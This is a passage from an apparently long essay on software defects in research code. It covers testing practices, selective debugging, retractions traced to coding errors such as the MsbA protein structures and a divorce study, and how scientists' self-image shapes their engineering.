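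*Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) gives the general form as f(g(X)) = h(f(X)), where f is the program, X is the input, g is a change to the input and h is the change that should follow in the output. For the blocks, g and h are both swaps. Ocean models have similar physical symmetries. The paper proposes using machine learning to find such relations automatically, but it describes work in progress, and people usually find them by hand. The developers in *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020), who wrote a program to schedule the pumps on oil pipelines, checked that delivering more oil raised the pumping cost and that raising the afternoon electricity price reduced afternoon pumping. Such tests would catch a reversed sign, but probably not a cost that was 5 per cent too low.

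The other substitutes also have weaknesses. Kanewala and Bieman note that many problems have no exact solution, and that people make mistakes when deriving the solutions that do exist. Simplified data may never trigger the rounding problems that appear in real use. When a program disagrees with an experiment, the theory may be wrong rather than the code. Kanewala and Bieman found no studies that measured how well the established substitutes detect subtle faults. They did find evaluations of metamorphic testing, including one on programs that solve differential equations, where the technique exposed faults that special cases could not. But they found no sign that scientists used it outside research on testing. Their search dates from January 2013, so it misses later uses such as the pipeline project.

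### How often scientists test and review

These checks help only if researchers run them. Hannay and colleagues surveyed 1,972 scientists in late 2008 and asked how important they considered eight software engineering concepts and how well they understood them. The gap between importance and understanding was widest for testing, with the share who rated it important 13.6 percentage points higher than the share who claimed to understand it well. The researchers did not ask how often respondents tested their code.

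For *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, Carver, Weber and colleagues (2022) emailed about 73,000 holders of large American research grants, as well as lists of research software developers. They received 1,149 responses. Most respondents were experienced academics, and 63 per cent were faculty.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent figures. It draws on 868 responses from scientists who program, recruited in July and August 2025 through research software communities, newsletters and a University of Michigan mailing list. Graduate students were the largest group (331), and only 21 respondents called themselves research software engineers. Half of all respondents had seven years of programming experience or less.

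The survey covered four practices: version control (a system that records every change to the code), testing, code review and continuous integration (running checks automatically after each change). Respondents said whether they knew each practice and, if so, how often they used it. About 65 per cent knew version control, and 41 per cent used it most of the time or always. Only 26 per cent had heard of continuous integration, and 9 per cent used it more than half the time. Fewer than half of those who knew a given type of test used it regularly. Of all respondents, 22 per cent were unfamiliar with all four.

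Experienced programmers used these practices more, but the correlation was only 0.29, so experience accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Use also varied by field, with respondents in computer and information science averaging 2.49 on a combined score for the four practices, those in geoscience 1.86 and those in the life sciences 1.23. Computer science still led after the researchers adjusted for experience. Field and experience together explain about 14 per cent of the variation, so most of it must come from something else, such as the project, the supervisor or noise in people's answers.

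*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 respondents to the same survey who used AI tools for programming. The table compares its figures with the earlier ones. A system test runs a whole program rather than one piece of it.

| Practice | Carver and colleagues: frequent use | O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty: regular use |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 51% | 28.7% |
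| System tests | 27% | 18.6% |
| Regression tests | 24% | 17.6% |
| Code review | 34% | 33.6% |

The surveys can't establish a decline or any other trend. The earlier survey put its testing questions to people who developed software, many of them senior, while students make up 40 per cent of the later group. The answer scales also differed, and there are no frequency figures from 2008. Only 99 people answered the earlier question about review, all of whom had volunteered for extra questions on development. Both surveys do show that most scientists who program don't regularly use regression tests or code review. The true rates may be lower, because people who program only casually were less likely to hear about these surveys.

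It is less clear why research teams don't test their code more. Eisty (2022) calls for a change of culture so that teams value testing. But the 2008 survey suggests that many scientists already consider testing important and don't know enough about it, although respondents may have overstated how much they value it. Funding also matters. Fewer than 35 per cent of the developers who answered Carver and colleagues said their funding adequately supported testing.

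### Checks that the surveys do not count

A scientist could fairly object that these questions measure the habits of software companies. Someone who has never heard the term "unit test" may still compare a simulation with a textbook solution after every change. Hannay and colleagues say that scientists have concentrated on tests based on mathematical insight into their problem, and that they commonly save the output of a verified program to compare with later versions. Hannay and colleagues suspect that scientists mostly reinvented this technique, known as regression testing. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, citing observations of experienced computational scientists who were very suspicious of their code but did nothing that a software engineer would call testing.

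The accounts that O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty collected include examples of such checks. Each respondent described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. One made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. Another used a small dataset with a known regression result, and a third worked out a few electrical current balances by hand. All of these count as test oracles, but a survey limited to unit tests could miss them.

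But they were not typical.

| How respondents checked the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
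| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI tool | 0.4% |

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty think the formality of a check matters less than whether it brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the tool. At most 115 of the 506 accounts, or 23 per cent, mention any outside evidence, even on a generous count that includes documentation, earlier results, automated tests, other people, hand calculations and second AI tools. The true share is probably higher, since people leave things out of short answers. The researchers also counted phrases like "I tested it" as running the code, unless the respondent clearly meant a set of tests.

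Some of these tasks needed little checking. If someone asks for thicker lines on a graph, a glance is enough. People also took more care over harder problems. Just 7 of the 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing relied only on running the code, compared with 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging. So the objection is partly right, and scientists check their code more than low rates of formal testing suggest. But an informal check usually happens once, while an automated test runs again after every change. In many informal checks, the researcher also judges only whether the result looks right, which depends on what they expected to see.

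### Selective debugging

In *Error detection bias in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher writing as neq1 describes going back through the code when an analysis gives an unexpected result, and sometimes finding a mistake, but checking more casually when the result is expected. If this selective debugging is common, the defects that survive will tend to be those that produce expected results.

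The post uses the example of relative risk, which is how common a disease is among people exposed to something divided by how common it is among everyone else. Suppose researchers expect a ratio of about 1.5 and would accept anything from 0.9 to 2.0 without surprise. If a defect turns a true 1.5 into 3, they will search the code and probably find the defect. If the true ratio is 3 and a defect turns it into 1.5, they will probably publish 1.5 and miss a discovery.

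To see how strong the effect could be, suppose 100 analyses each have a defect that makes the result wrong, and half of the wrong results fall within the expected range. The researchers find 80 per cent of the defects behind surprising results, but only 20 per cent of the others. That leaves 10 surprising wrong results and 40 expected ones, so 80 per cent of the remaining errors agree with what the researchers believed.

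One commenter on the post replied that wrong code will rarely produce a nearly correct answer by accident, because so few of the possible answers are close to the correct one. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 wrong results fall within the expected range. With the same search rates, 8 of those go unnoticed, along with 18 of the 90 surprising ones. Expected results then make up 31 per cent of the remaining errors, up from 10 per cent before anyone searched. If the commenter is right, the effect is smaller but its direction is the same, because the direction depends only on people searching harder after a surprise. The objection is less persuasive when the expected range is as wide as 0.9 to 2.0, or when a defect changes the result only slightly.

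There is reasonable evidence that people search harder for errors when a result surprises them. Several commenters on the post recognised the habit in their own work. One described biologists who try another method of aligning protein sequences if the first gives a surprising result, and stop once the output looks right. In the accounts of AI use, one respondent would "see if I get the results I want", and another checked whether results "look reasonable and match what I expect". O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty also cite a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts first checked what the tool had done, then whether the data made sense once something looked off.

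Particle physicists address this problem with blinding, which hides results from the researchers while they develop their code. A physicist who commented on the post had measured two quantities that theory predicted to be below 1 per cent. During development, the program added the same unknown random number to every result, so the physicist could see whether a change to the code altered the result, but not whether the result agreed with theory. Removing the random number required a review committee's permission. Blinding removes the incentive to stop debugging when the expected answer appears, but it doesn't find defects. A question at the physicist's thesis defence later exposed a sign error in the code, which had little effect on the result.

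The evidence that selective debugging has distorted published science is much weaker. The post offers only a guess that coding errors may have affected results in at least 20 per cent of published studies, and it doesn't address whether those errors favoured the results researchers expected. People also don't always check their code after a surprising result, as shown by the scientists who blamed their physics. Researchers could test for selective debugging directly by planting defects in analysis scripts, making half of the defects produce the result the analyst expects, and counting how many of each kind people find.

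### What AI coding assistants change

An AI assistant can write a hundred lines in seconds, so the person using it has more code to check and knows less about how it works. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues asked users of these tools to rate statements such as "I complete programming tasks faster when using this tool", and averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity. The score had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of lines of generated code people typically accepted at once, higher than with any other single factor in the survey. People who accepted more than 100 lines at a time felt the most productive. One of the statements was about producing more lines of code, which could have created the link by itself, but the correlation was still 0.28 without that statement.

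Less experienced people and those who used testing, review and similar practices less also felt more productive. The researchers suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than whether they have validated it. This is possible, but the data also fit other explanations. Beginners may really gain the most, and some people accept a long block as a skeleton and then rewrite it. The number of accepted lines explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived productivity, and the survey did not measure whether anyone's code was correct.

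O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked respondents how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI tool's output. This confidence had no detectable relation to the kinds or number of checks they reported. It rose with their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Respondents described their checks in short written answers, which are a crude measure of what they did, so a real relation could have gone undetected. Still, a researcher's assurance that they have checked AI-generated code seems to be poor evidence of how they checked it. Respondents with less than about four years of experience also tended to trust the tool more than themselves, which leaves them badly placed to spot its mistakes.

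Practice may not solve this if the tool writes the code. In a randomised experiment cited by O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that using a conversational assistant impaired programmers' understanding of code and their ability to debug it, without significantly improving their efficiency on average.

AI assistants can find defects as well as introduce them. One respondent, while reviewing a paper that contained a mistake, described the problem to ChatGPT, which immediately located the error in about 2,000 lines of code. Few reviewers would have read that much code themselves. But this respondent already knew that something was wrong. If researchers consulted assistants only when a result surprised them, they would debug those results more efficiently but still leave the results they expected unchecked.

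These surveys date from the summer of 2025, when most respondents pasted questions into a chat window. Agents now run code, repair errors and write their own tests, and O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty expect scientists to spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether an agent's checks are adequate. Agents could make testing far more common, since the labour of writing tests was one reason to skip them, but they do not supply a test oracle. If an agent assumes that heat flows between the two metal blocks at 0.20 times the temperature difference, its program will give 64 and 16 degrees, its test will check for those same values, and the test will pass even if the assumption is wrong.

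## Coding errors that led to retractions

Most defects in research code never become public. The main exceptions are those that lead to retractions, in which authors or a journal withdraw a published paper. A few retractions are documented well enough to trace a false conclusion to a few lines of code.

### Five protein structures and a swapped sign

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across bacterial membranes. Such proteins contribute to antibiotic resistance. The group retracted three of the papers in December 2006 and the other two soon after. By then, other work had cited the five papers 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

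To find a protein's structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of it and measure the brightness of thousands of spots in the scattered beam. The spots come in pairs of nearly equal brightness. Small differences within each pair, caused by heavy atoms in the crystal, help locate the protein's atoms and distinguish the structure from its mirror image. Chang's group converted its measurements with a program written in the laboratory, which swapped the two members of each pair. A pair measured as 105 and 100 would have come out as 100 and 105. The swap reversed the sign of every difference, so the resulting map was a mirror image of the true structure.

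The crystallographer Brian Matthews doubted that this explanation was adequate. In passages quoted in Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud*, he accepts that swapped pairs can produce a mirror-image map, but argues that getting one "should immediately signal that an error had occurred". He adds that the 2001 MsbA structure fitted the data extraordinarily badly, and that the group discounted the poor fit.

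In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) reversed the signs of measurements from two other proteins and ran standard software on them to see whether such a mistake would be detected. The quality statistics were almost the same as with the correct signs. The map itself could still reveal the mistake, because protein helices normally twist to the right but twist to the left in a mirror image. The direction of the twist is visible in a detailed map but very hard to see at 4.5 ångströms, the coarse resolution of the 2001 study.

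Jeffrey nevertheless agrees with Matthews that the group should have caught the mistake when it interpreted the map. It built a normal protein model into a mirror-image map, so essentially every atom was in the wrong place. The group blamed the poor fit on disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which gave the software far more freedom to match the data. A standard measure of misfit then fell by 7 percentage points, to a value that was not unusual for such a low-resolution structure. Jeffrey thinks the group cared more about getting this number into the publishable range than about how well the model matched the map. The coding defect caused the original error, but poor use of sound software helped it go undetected. Chang told Jeffrey that the faulty program's source code was unavailable, so nobody outside the group could inspect it.

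Some researchers had doubts from the beginning. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his team knew the structure was wrong but couldn't prove why. *And the second shall be first* (Petsko, 2007) describes scientists who could not publish their results because the results contradicted the structures, and one who was refused a grant for the same reason. Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher settled the matter only in September 2006, when they published a detailed structure of a related protein. Chang blamed about ten lines of code and said of the program's output, "I didn't question it then".

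### Dropouts counted as divorces

In March 2015, the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham reported that older American couples were more likely to divorce if the wife fell seriously ill, but not if the husband did. They had analysed 2,701 marriages from a long-running survey. Newspapers in the United States and Britain covered the finding.

Retraction Watch's article *To our horror* (2015) prints the faulty line of code, which recorded a divorce whenever a variable for either spouse was not zero. The statistics package, Stata, marks a missing answer with a special nonzero value, so the program counted a divorce when someone left the survey. The corrected line also requires that neither spouse's value be missing.

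The journal published a new version that September. Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015) gives the figures from both versions.

| Outcome of the marriage | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 32% | 6% |
| Still married | 44% | 34% |
| Lost from the survey | under 1% | 35% |

Two other sociologists, I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown, found the mistake shortly after publication. They were studying divorce after the age of 50 with the same survey and had estimated that 5 per cent of the sample divorced, so they asked Karraker why her figure was different. She sent them her code the same day, and they spotted the faulty line. Their estimate had served as a test oracle, exposing an error that nobody noticed when Karraker and Latham showed the paper to senior scholars, presented it at conferences and took it through several rounds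 of peer review. A simple plausibility check might also have caught the error, since a survey that follows older people for years will almost certainly lose more than 1 per cent of couples.

In the corrected analysis, the difference between wives' and husbands' illness disappeared when all four diseases were taken together, but remained for heart problems. Several readers of Retraction Watch thought reporting the heart result was an attempt to salvage a failed study, and they have a point. Even if illness had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one positive result.

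The evidence that a coding error caused the false result is stronger here than in the protein case, because the same authors fixed one line, reran the analysis on the same data and got a different answer.

### Coding defects and other honest mistakes

Such cases are hard to count, partly because "coding error" has two meanings. Social scientists also use "coding" to mean turning answers into numbers, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no, which a person can get wrong without writing any code. Retraction notices also mix several kinds of mistake that would need different remedies.

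| Kind of mistake | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding defect | The program does something its author did not intend | Missing answers count as divorces |
| Data-handling mistake | The data are wrong, whatever the program does | Someone enters data incorrectly for six subjects |
| Misuse of sound software | The program works, but the researcher asks it for the wrong thing | A statistical model leaves out variation between groups |

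Some notices fit more than one row. For example, a coding error or a spreadsheet mistake could switch the treatment and control groups.

*The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count. The team started with 21,252 records from Retraction Watch's database and selected medical papers published between 2011 and January 2020 that were retracted over problems with data or analysis, excluding gross misconduct. Two reviewers read each of the 884 remaining notices. They found problems with generating or acquiring data in 42 per cent and problems with preparing or analysing data in 28 per cent, with 4 per cent in both groups. The rest were too vague or described other causes. Half the papers were retracted within a year of publication.

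These figures include an unknown number of coding defects. The 28 per cent includes unsuitable statistical methods. The 42 per cent may include some coding defects, such as a faulty database query that pulls the wrong patients' records. The reviewers initially disagreed about the reason for 32 per cent of the notices, which had a median length of only 109 words.

Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, emailed researchers whose retracted papers Retraction Watch had tagged with data-management errors. Fewer than 5 per cent responded. Of the 217 who gave usable answers, 120 said that such errors had not caused the retraction. Either the tags are often wrong or many researchers dispute the official reason, and both possibilities weaken any statistics based on retraction notices. Among the others, the most common type of error was incorrect processing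 or analysis (16 of 85 answers), and the most common cause was inattention (13 of 93). With so few respondents, these rankings could easily change in another sample.

In *Retracted articles use less free and open-source software and cite it worse*, Schindler, Yan and colleagues (2023) analysed the software mentioned in 1,924 retraction notices and 3,271 retracted articles, and compared the articles with others matched by publication year, field and journal rank. They identified some retractions caused by software errors or misuse. Retracted articles mentioned less free and open-source software than the matched ones, and were less likely to follow the guidelines for citing it.

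Open-source software may make mistakes easier to catch, since anyone can read it. But people who choose it may also differ in training, or work in groups with stricter habits, and matching by year, field and journal does not remove those differences. Fraud also complicates this comparison. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, a study of 381 retracted papers, 75 per cent of the retractions involved misconduct and 15 per cent were for data errors without misconduct. If other fields are similar, most papers in a comparison of all retracted articles were retracted for reasons other than honest coding mistakes.

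### Why retractions undercount defects

A coding error leads to a retraction only if it changes the paper's conclusion, somebody finds it, and the authors or the journal then act. Few errors are likely to meet all three conditions.

*Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the share of all articles ever retracted at 0.02 to 0.04 per cent, rising to about 0.2 per cent today. If 0.04 per cent of papers are retracted, 15 per cent of those retractions are for honest data errors, as in rheumatology, and 28 per cent of those errors concern preparation or analysis, as in Baldridge and colleagues' review, then about 17 papers in a million are retracted for honest errors in preparing or analysing data. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different fields and periods.

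The table shows two invented ways to arrive at 20 retractions from a million papers that rely on code.

| | Many defects, few found | Few defects, most found |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that rely on code | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A defect makes a reported number wrong | 100,000 (10%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| The conclusion changes | 10,000 (10% of those) | 50 (50%) |
| Somebody finds the defect | 200 (2%) | 40 (80%) |
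| The paper is retracted | 20 (10%) | 20 (50%) |

The 20 retractions are consistent with both columns. In the left-hand column, one paper in ten contains a wrong number and one in a hundred has a wrong conclusion, which is 500 times the retraction rate. In the right-hand column, almost all papers are sound.

Other evidence makes the left-hand column more believable, at least for the share of defects that anyone finds. Only 9 of the 786 full papers that Baldridge and colleagues read mentioned sharing code or using other tools for reproducing an analysis. Lin and Brown found the mistake in the divorce study because they happened to be analysing the same survey and Karraker had kept her code and was willing to share it. In several other cases on Retraction Watch, the authors or their students found the error themselves, but authors have no such chance with a script they never reopen. The psychologist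 Mitch Brown found an error in his own code while preparing a follow-up study.

Authors also have reasons to keep quiet about a defect. Nearly half of Kovacs and colleagues' respondents gave the stress of retraction the highest possible rating. Most had changed how they worked, usually for the better, but one reported lesson was never to admit errors publicly. Respondents also wanted clearer rules on when a mistake calls for retraction rather than correction. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found large differences between publishers, so the same defect could plausibly lead to a retraction at one journal and a short correction at another.

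Gilbert Gee, who edited the journal that published the divorce study, wrote that he would not be surprised if coding errors were fairly common and the known ones only the "tip of the iceberg". This is an informed guess, milder than Soergel's estimate that a typical large analysis is almost certain to be wrong. The known cases are also an unusual sample, because in both cases above other scientists had an independent result that clearly disagreed with the published one. A defect that moves an estimate from 5 to 6 per cent is much less likely to be noticed, even if such defects are far more common.

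A false result can stay in circulation after its paper is retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers. For 115 of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a language model trained on the collection could learn the finding without learning about the retraction.

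### Corrected papers in AI research

Well-documented cases from AI safety and machine learning are scarce, and the best of them are not retractions. The clearest involves SABRE, a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. A leading security conference accepted the SABRE paper in 2024. Its evaluation measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that a defect in the evaluation code had hidden the information an attack uses to work out how to change the input, so the attacks failed and the defence looked strong. After Carlini corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0 per cent.

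In response, a revised version of SABRE added a new component, but the component contained another defect, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below that of an undefended baseline. Carlini broke two later versions, one by disabling a single line and the other by adding a minus sign to a setting of the attack. The safety measure failed as well as the paper, since anyone who had relied on the published score would have trusted a defence that did not work.

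Two papers from 2026 disclose defects in their own work. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, a study of safety in models that process both images and text, reports a defect that had only a modest effect on the numbers, but correcting it reversed the paper's central conclusion. The authors kept the old tables so that readers could see what had changed. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* describes a defect in an experiment on testing code written by AI. The experimental software capped the length of outputs without checking whether the cap had cut any short. A final review of the finished analysis found the problem in four of the counted results. After the authors corrected the software and reran the affected parts, a statistically significant result was no longer significant.

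These cases show that a small defect can reverse a conclusion in AI safety research, but not how often this happens or whether AI research is better or worse than other fields. The researchers who disclosed their own defects had checked unusually carefully, and similar defects in less careful projects would go unreported. The shortage of retractions is also weak evidence that errors are rare, because AI researchers often publish preprints, which they can correct without a retraction. Unrelated events can also dominate retraction counts for computing. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* found that a single event accounts for most of the retraction record of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computing publisher.

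Checks of published machine-learning papers find far more errors than retractions would suggest. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 49 papers on programs that predict where software defects will occur. They found demonstrable errors in 22, mostly inconsistent figures in tables of right and wrong predictions. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on the language model GPT-5 and found an average of 5.9 objective mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, though many were probably minor. Human experts confirmed 83 per cent of a sample of the mistakes the checker flagged.

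Neither study examined the code behind the papers. An inconsistent table may come from a coding defect or a typing mistake, and a silent coding error can leave a table consistent. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) assembled 1,225 withdrawn papers to test whether AI reviewers could spot the critical problem in each. It excluded papers withdrawn because of code defects, since a reviewer would be unlikely to detect these from the manuscript.

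After *Science* issued a formal warning about inconsistencies in a paper on using AI chatbots to debunk conspiracy theories, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan called for journals to run papers' code themselves, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. Nyhan and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own. Running a paper's code would reveal numbers that don't match the paper's own analysis, but it would not have caught the silent error in the divorce study.

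## How researchers' professional self-image affects their engineering

Retractions show the damage that software defects can do. Researchers' professional self-image may contribute to such defects by leading them to skip tests and reviews. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from interviews and questionnaires.

### Professional end-user developers

The idea owes a lot to Judith Segal, a computing researcher at the Open University in Britain. In *Some Problems of Professional End User Developers* (2007), she uses "professional end user developers" to mean people, such as research scientists, who write software to further their own professional goals. They are experts in their field and learn programming languages easily, but have no formal training in software engineering. They think of themselves as physicists or biologists rather than developers.

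Segal drew on four field studies, with recorded interviews as her main evidence.

| Group | Purpose of the software | What a failure could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Financial mathematicians at a consultancy | To model markets so that consultants could advise clients | Loss of reputation, or a lawsuit that bankrupts the firm |
| Planetary scientists | To run laboratory instruments and analyse the output | Undetected errors in the science |
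| Space scientists, using components from professional engineers | To run instruments in space | Large financial loss and errors in the science |
| Biologists working with professional developers (study just begun) | To provide shared infrastructure for laboratories | Lost or corrupted data |

Despite these stakes, Segal found that the dominant culture treated programming as secondary to the main work. A planetary scientist told her that building an instrument's hardware was "real work" and writing the software to run it was not. People also underestimated how much effort programming took. One scientist said colleagues imagined writing a program in half an hour over lunch. The space scientists' team gave the job of project programmer to a man whose only preparation was a university coding course and who wanted it as a way into space science.

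Testing was undisciplined. Scientists who wrote programs for their own use could fix them when the output looked wrong. They rarely wrote documentation and didn't expect anyone else to understand their code. One space scientist kept all their old programs but tended to start from scratch because they had forgotten how the old ones worked.

One of the consultancy's models had failed embarrassingly when a client wanted the output in a different format, so the chief executive introduced a manual to make testing routine. Staff still cut tests short when they were busy, because they judged, not always consciously, that delivering late was riskier than delivering a model they had not fully tested. Professional developers might well have done the same, so self-image is not the most obvious explanation for the incomplete testing.

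Segal accepts that such problems are not unique to these groups, but argues that their culture makes the problems worse. She had no comparison group of professional developers and did not count defects, so her studies cannot show how much worse. She also cites a contrary finding from 2006, that scientists who wrote software for high-end computers regularly ran regression tests. In *Software Development Cultures and Cooperation Problems*, a later study of a mixed team, Segal blamed the same culture for problems with cooperation, but acknowledged that it did not fully explain them.

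### Programming as a way of acquiring knowledge

The five kinds of knowledge behind a scientific program, mentioned earlier, come from the work of Diane Kelly of the Royal Military College of Canada. Kelly largely accepts Segal's description of scientists who program, but doubts that they should be judged by ordinary engineering standards. In *Software Development Processes and Analysis Software*, Kelly and Harauz discuss the programs that nuclear engineers use to simulate events such as a valve's response to certain conditions. They describe writing this software as a process of discovery. The equations, approximations, data, code and hardware interact in ways that are hard to predict, so the scientist has to alternate between coding and testing to understand how they behave together. On this view, the work produces new understanding for the scientist as well as a program.

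Kelly and Harauz support this with an argument about project management. Agile methods, which deliver software in short cycles, fix a project's cost and schedule and let its scope and quality vary. But a partial answer to a scientific question is usually useless, and a wrong answer is worse than none. As some scientists put it, "the software must never lie to me". Scientists therefore have to fix scope and quality and let cost and schedule vary. So a scientist who ignores the standard methods may care more about correctness than a developer who follows them.

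Kelly and Harauz (2012), in *A New Paradigm for the Development of Analysis Software*, studied SOPHT, a program that simulates heat transport in CANDU nuclear power plants. They compared its 1980 version with two versions from 1998, using its shared data structures as a guide to changes in the rest of the code. The general-purpose 1998 version had more than twice as many of these structures, largely because engineers had added new scientific models, but it kept 51 of the original 54. The program's core remained stable through 18 years of scientific additions, without the decay that software engineers often describe.

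SOPHT is an award-winning program, so it shows what is possible rather than what is typical. Its stable structure also doesn't prove that its results are correct. Its developers worked under a regulator, and eleven of the new data structures addressed regulatory concerns by keeping old studies reproducible or identifying versions. Kelly and Harauz add that there are surprisingly few known cases of software mistakes causing problems in science. This is weak support because known cases undercount mistakes, just as retractions undercount defects.

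Their argument applies to only some AI software. It relies on an expert who examines the output and makes the final judgment, and their definition of analysis software excludes control software. A script that helps a researcher study a model's internal workings fits the definition fairly well, but a grader that issues thousands of rewards does not, because nobody interprets each score before it affects training.

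Segal and Kelly agree that scientists see software as a means to an end, but they expect different behaviour to follow. Segal's financial mathematicians and Kelly's nuclear scientists both regarded the program as a tool, and both faced serious consequences if it failed. Yet the mathematicians' consultancy put deadlines ahead of testing, while the nuclear scientists, at least by Kelly's account, put a trustworthy answer first. This suggests that self-image alone doesn't determine how researchers engineer software. Regulation may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

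### Confidence and guilt

People who don't consider themselves developers may also misjudge how much they know about development. Roscoe Bartlett came to scientific computing from chemical engineering and applied mathematics. When he joined Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, in 2001, he thought he knew enough to write good software. He began reading widely about software engineering in 2007 and was horrified to realise that he had written tens of thousands of lines of substandard code, which he had to help maintain.

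Bartlett suspected that many colleagues were in the same position, so Carver, Bartlett and colleagues surveyed 141 people through scientific computing mailing lists. *What Scientists and Engineers Think They Know About Software Engineering* presented the results in 2013. This survey is separate from the 2022 survey on testing that Carver also led. Most respondents (82 per cent) had doctorates, and they had largely taught themselves to develop software. When they ranked four ways of learning, with 4 for the one they used most, learning on their own averaged 3.4 and training courses 1.8.

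| Whose knowledge of software engineering | Share who considered it sufficient |
|---|---|
| Their own, for their project | 92% |
| Their team's, for the project | 79% |
| The field's, for advancing the field | 63% |

The same people reported low knowledge and use of several standard practices, including code review and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Carver and colleagues concluded that many scientists "don't know what they don't know". This is plausible, but someone can know enough for a small project without having used code review. The 92 and 63 per cent figures also come from different questions, one about a single project and the other about the progress of a whole field. Carver and colleagues warn that the answers are personal opinions and may not reflect reality.

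They also found that respondents almost always rated a practice's relevance to their work higher than their use of it. Self-image does not explain this gap well, because someone who sees testing as another profession's job and skips it would probably not call it relevant to their own. A lack of time or skill explains it better.

In *A Theory of Scientific Programming Efficacy*, Pertseva, Chang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 scientists and five computing support staff and found much less confidence. Seventeen of the scientists were anxious or apprehensive about coding. One economist with 22 years of experience did not trust himself to write production code. Eighteen felt guilty about not following software engineering guidelines. One professor felt guilty about not writing unit tests, even though he couldn't name a case where one would have caught a defect.

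Different samples may explain some of the contrast with the earlier survey. Pertseva and colleagues mainly interviewed academics who worked alone or in small teams, while the survey's mailing lists reached specialists in scientific computing. Researchers can also feel competent for their own projects and still fall short of an industry standard. The interviewers were researchers in software engineering and related fields, which may have encouraged interviewees to admit shortcomings.

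These scientists would have no reason to feel guilty about neglecting engineering standards if they really saw them as applying only to another profession. Many had also tried the practices, including nine who had attempted unit tests. Most of the nine found the tests futile or inapplicable to their work.

Pertseva and colleagues present their findings as a cycle. Scientists become more effective when they have technical skills, a collaborative atmosphere and engineering practices that suit their needs. Success makes them more confident, confidence makes them feel able to learn more, and learning improves their skills, especially when a little study of a tool brings some benefit. Guilt could slow this cycle by lowering confidence.

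The cycle is a reasonable hypothesis, but the interviews can't establish which factor comes first. A scientist may lose confidence because they struggle with a new tool, rather than the reverse. Pertseva and colleagues did not watch anyone work or check the software for defects. They define efficacy as the ability to create software that meets a scientist's needs at minimal development cost, so a scientist could seem highly effective while publishing a silent error.

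### The shared identity of research software engineers

Research software engineers are useful for studying self-image because many do similar work to other researchers who code, but belong to a profession centred on software. In psychology, social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. Uwasomba, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied the social identity of research software engineers in *Does social identity matter in software engineering?*, using over 28,000 social media posts, 1,700 blogs and survey responses from 381 people. They found that a collective identity had emerged and that it played a role in the engineers' professional wellbeing.

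The survey measured wellbeing, not code quality. An engineer who feels part of a profession may be happier at work and still write no more tests than before. *Call for survey participants who do software engineering in research* (Laird, 2021), which appears to be the invitation to the same survey, lists questions on identification with the profession, autonomy, job satisfaction, resilience and attitudes to automation. The question area closest to code quality is the resilience of the systems respondents work on, which they assess themselves.

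Research on commercial developers has the same gap. *Social Identity in Software Development* (2019) reports interviews with seven people, in which aspects of social identity seemed to affect their behaviour. *Both personality and social identity predict perceived software team productivity* (2026) used a survey of 71 software professionals. The outcome it measured was how productive they thought their teams were, and a team that skips testing could easily rate itself as productive.

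### Four routes from self-image to practice

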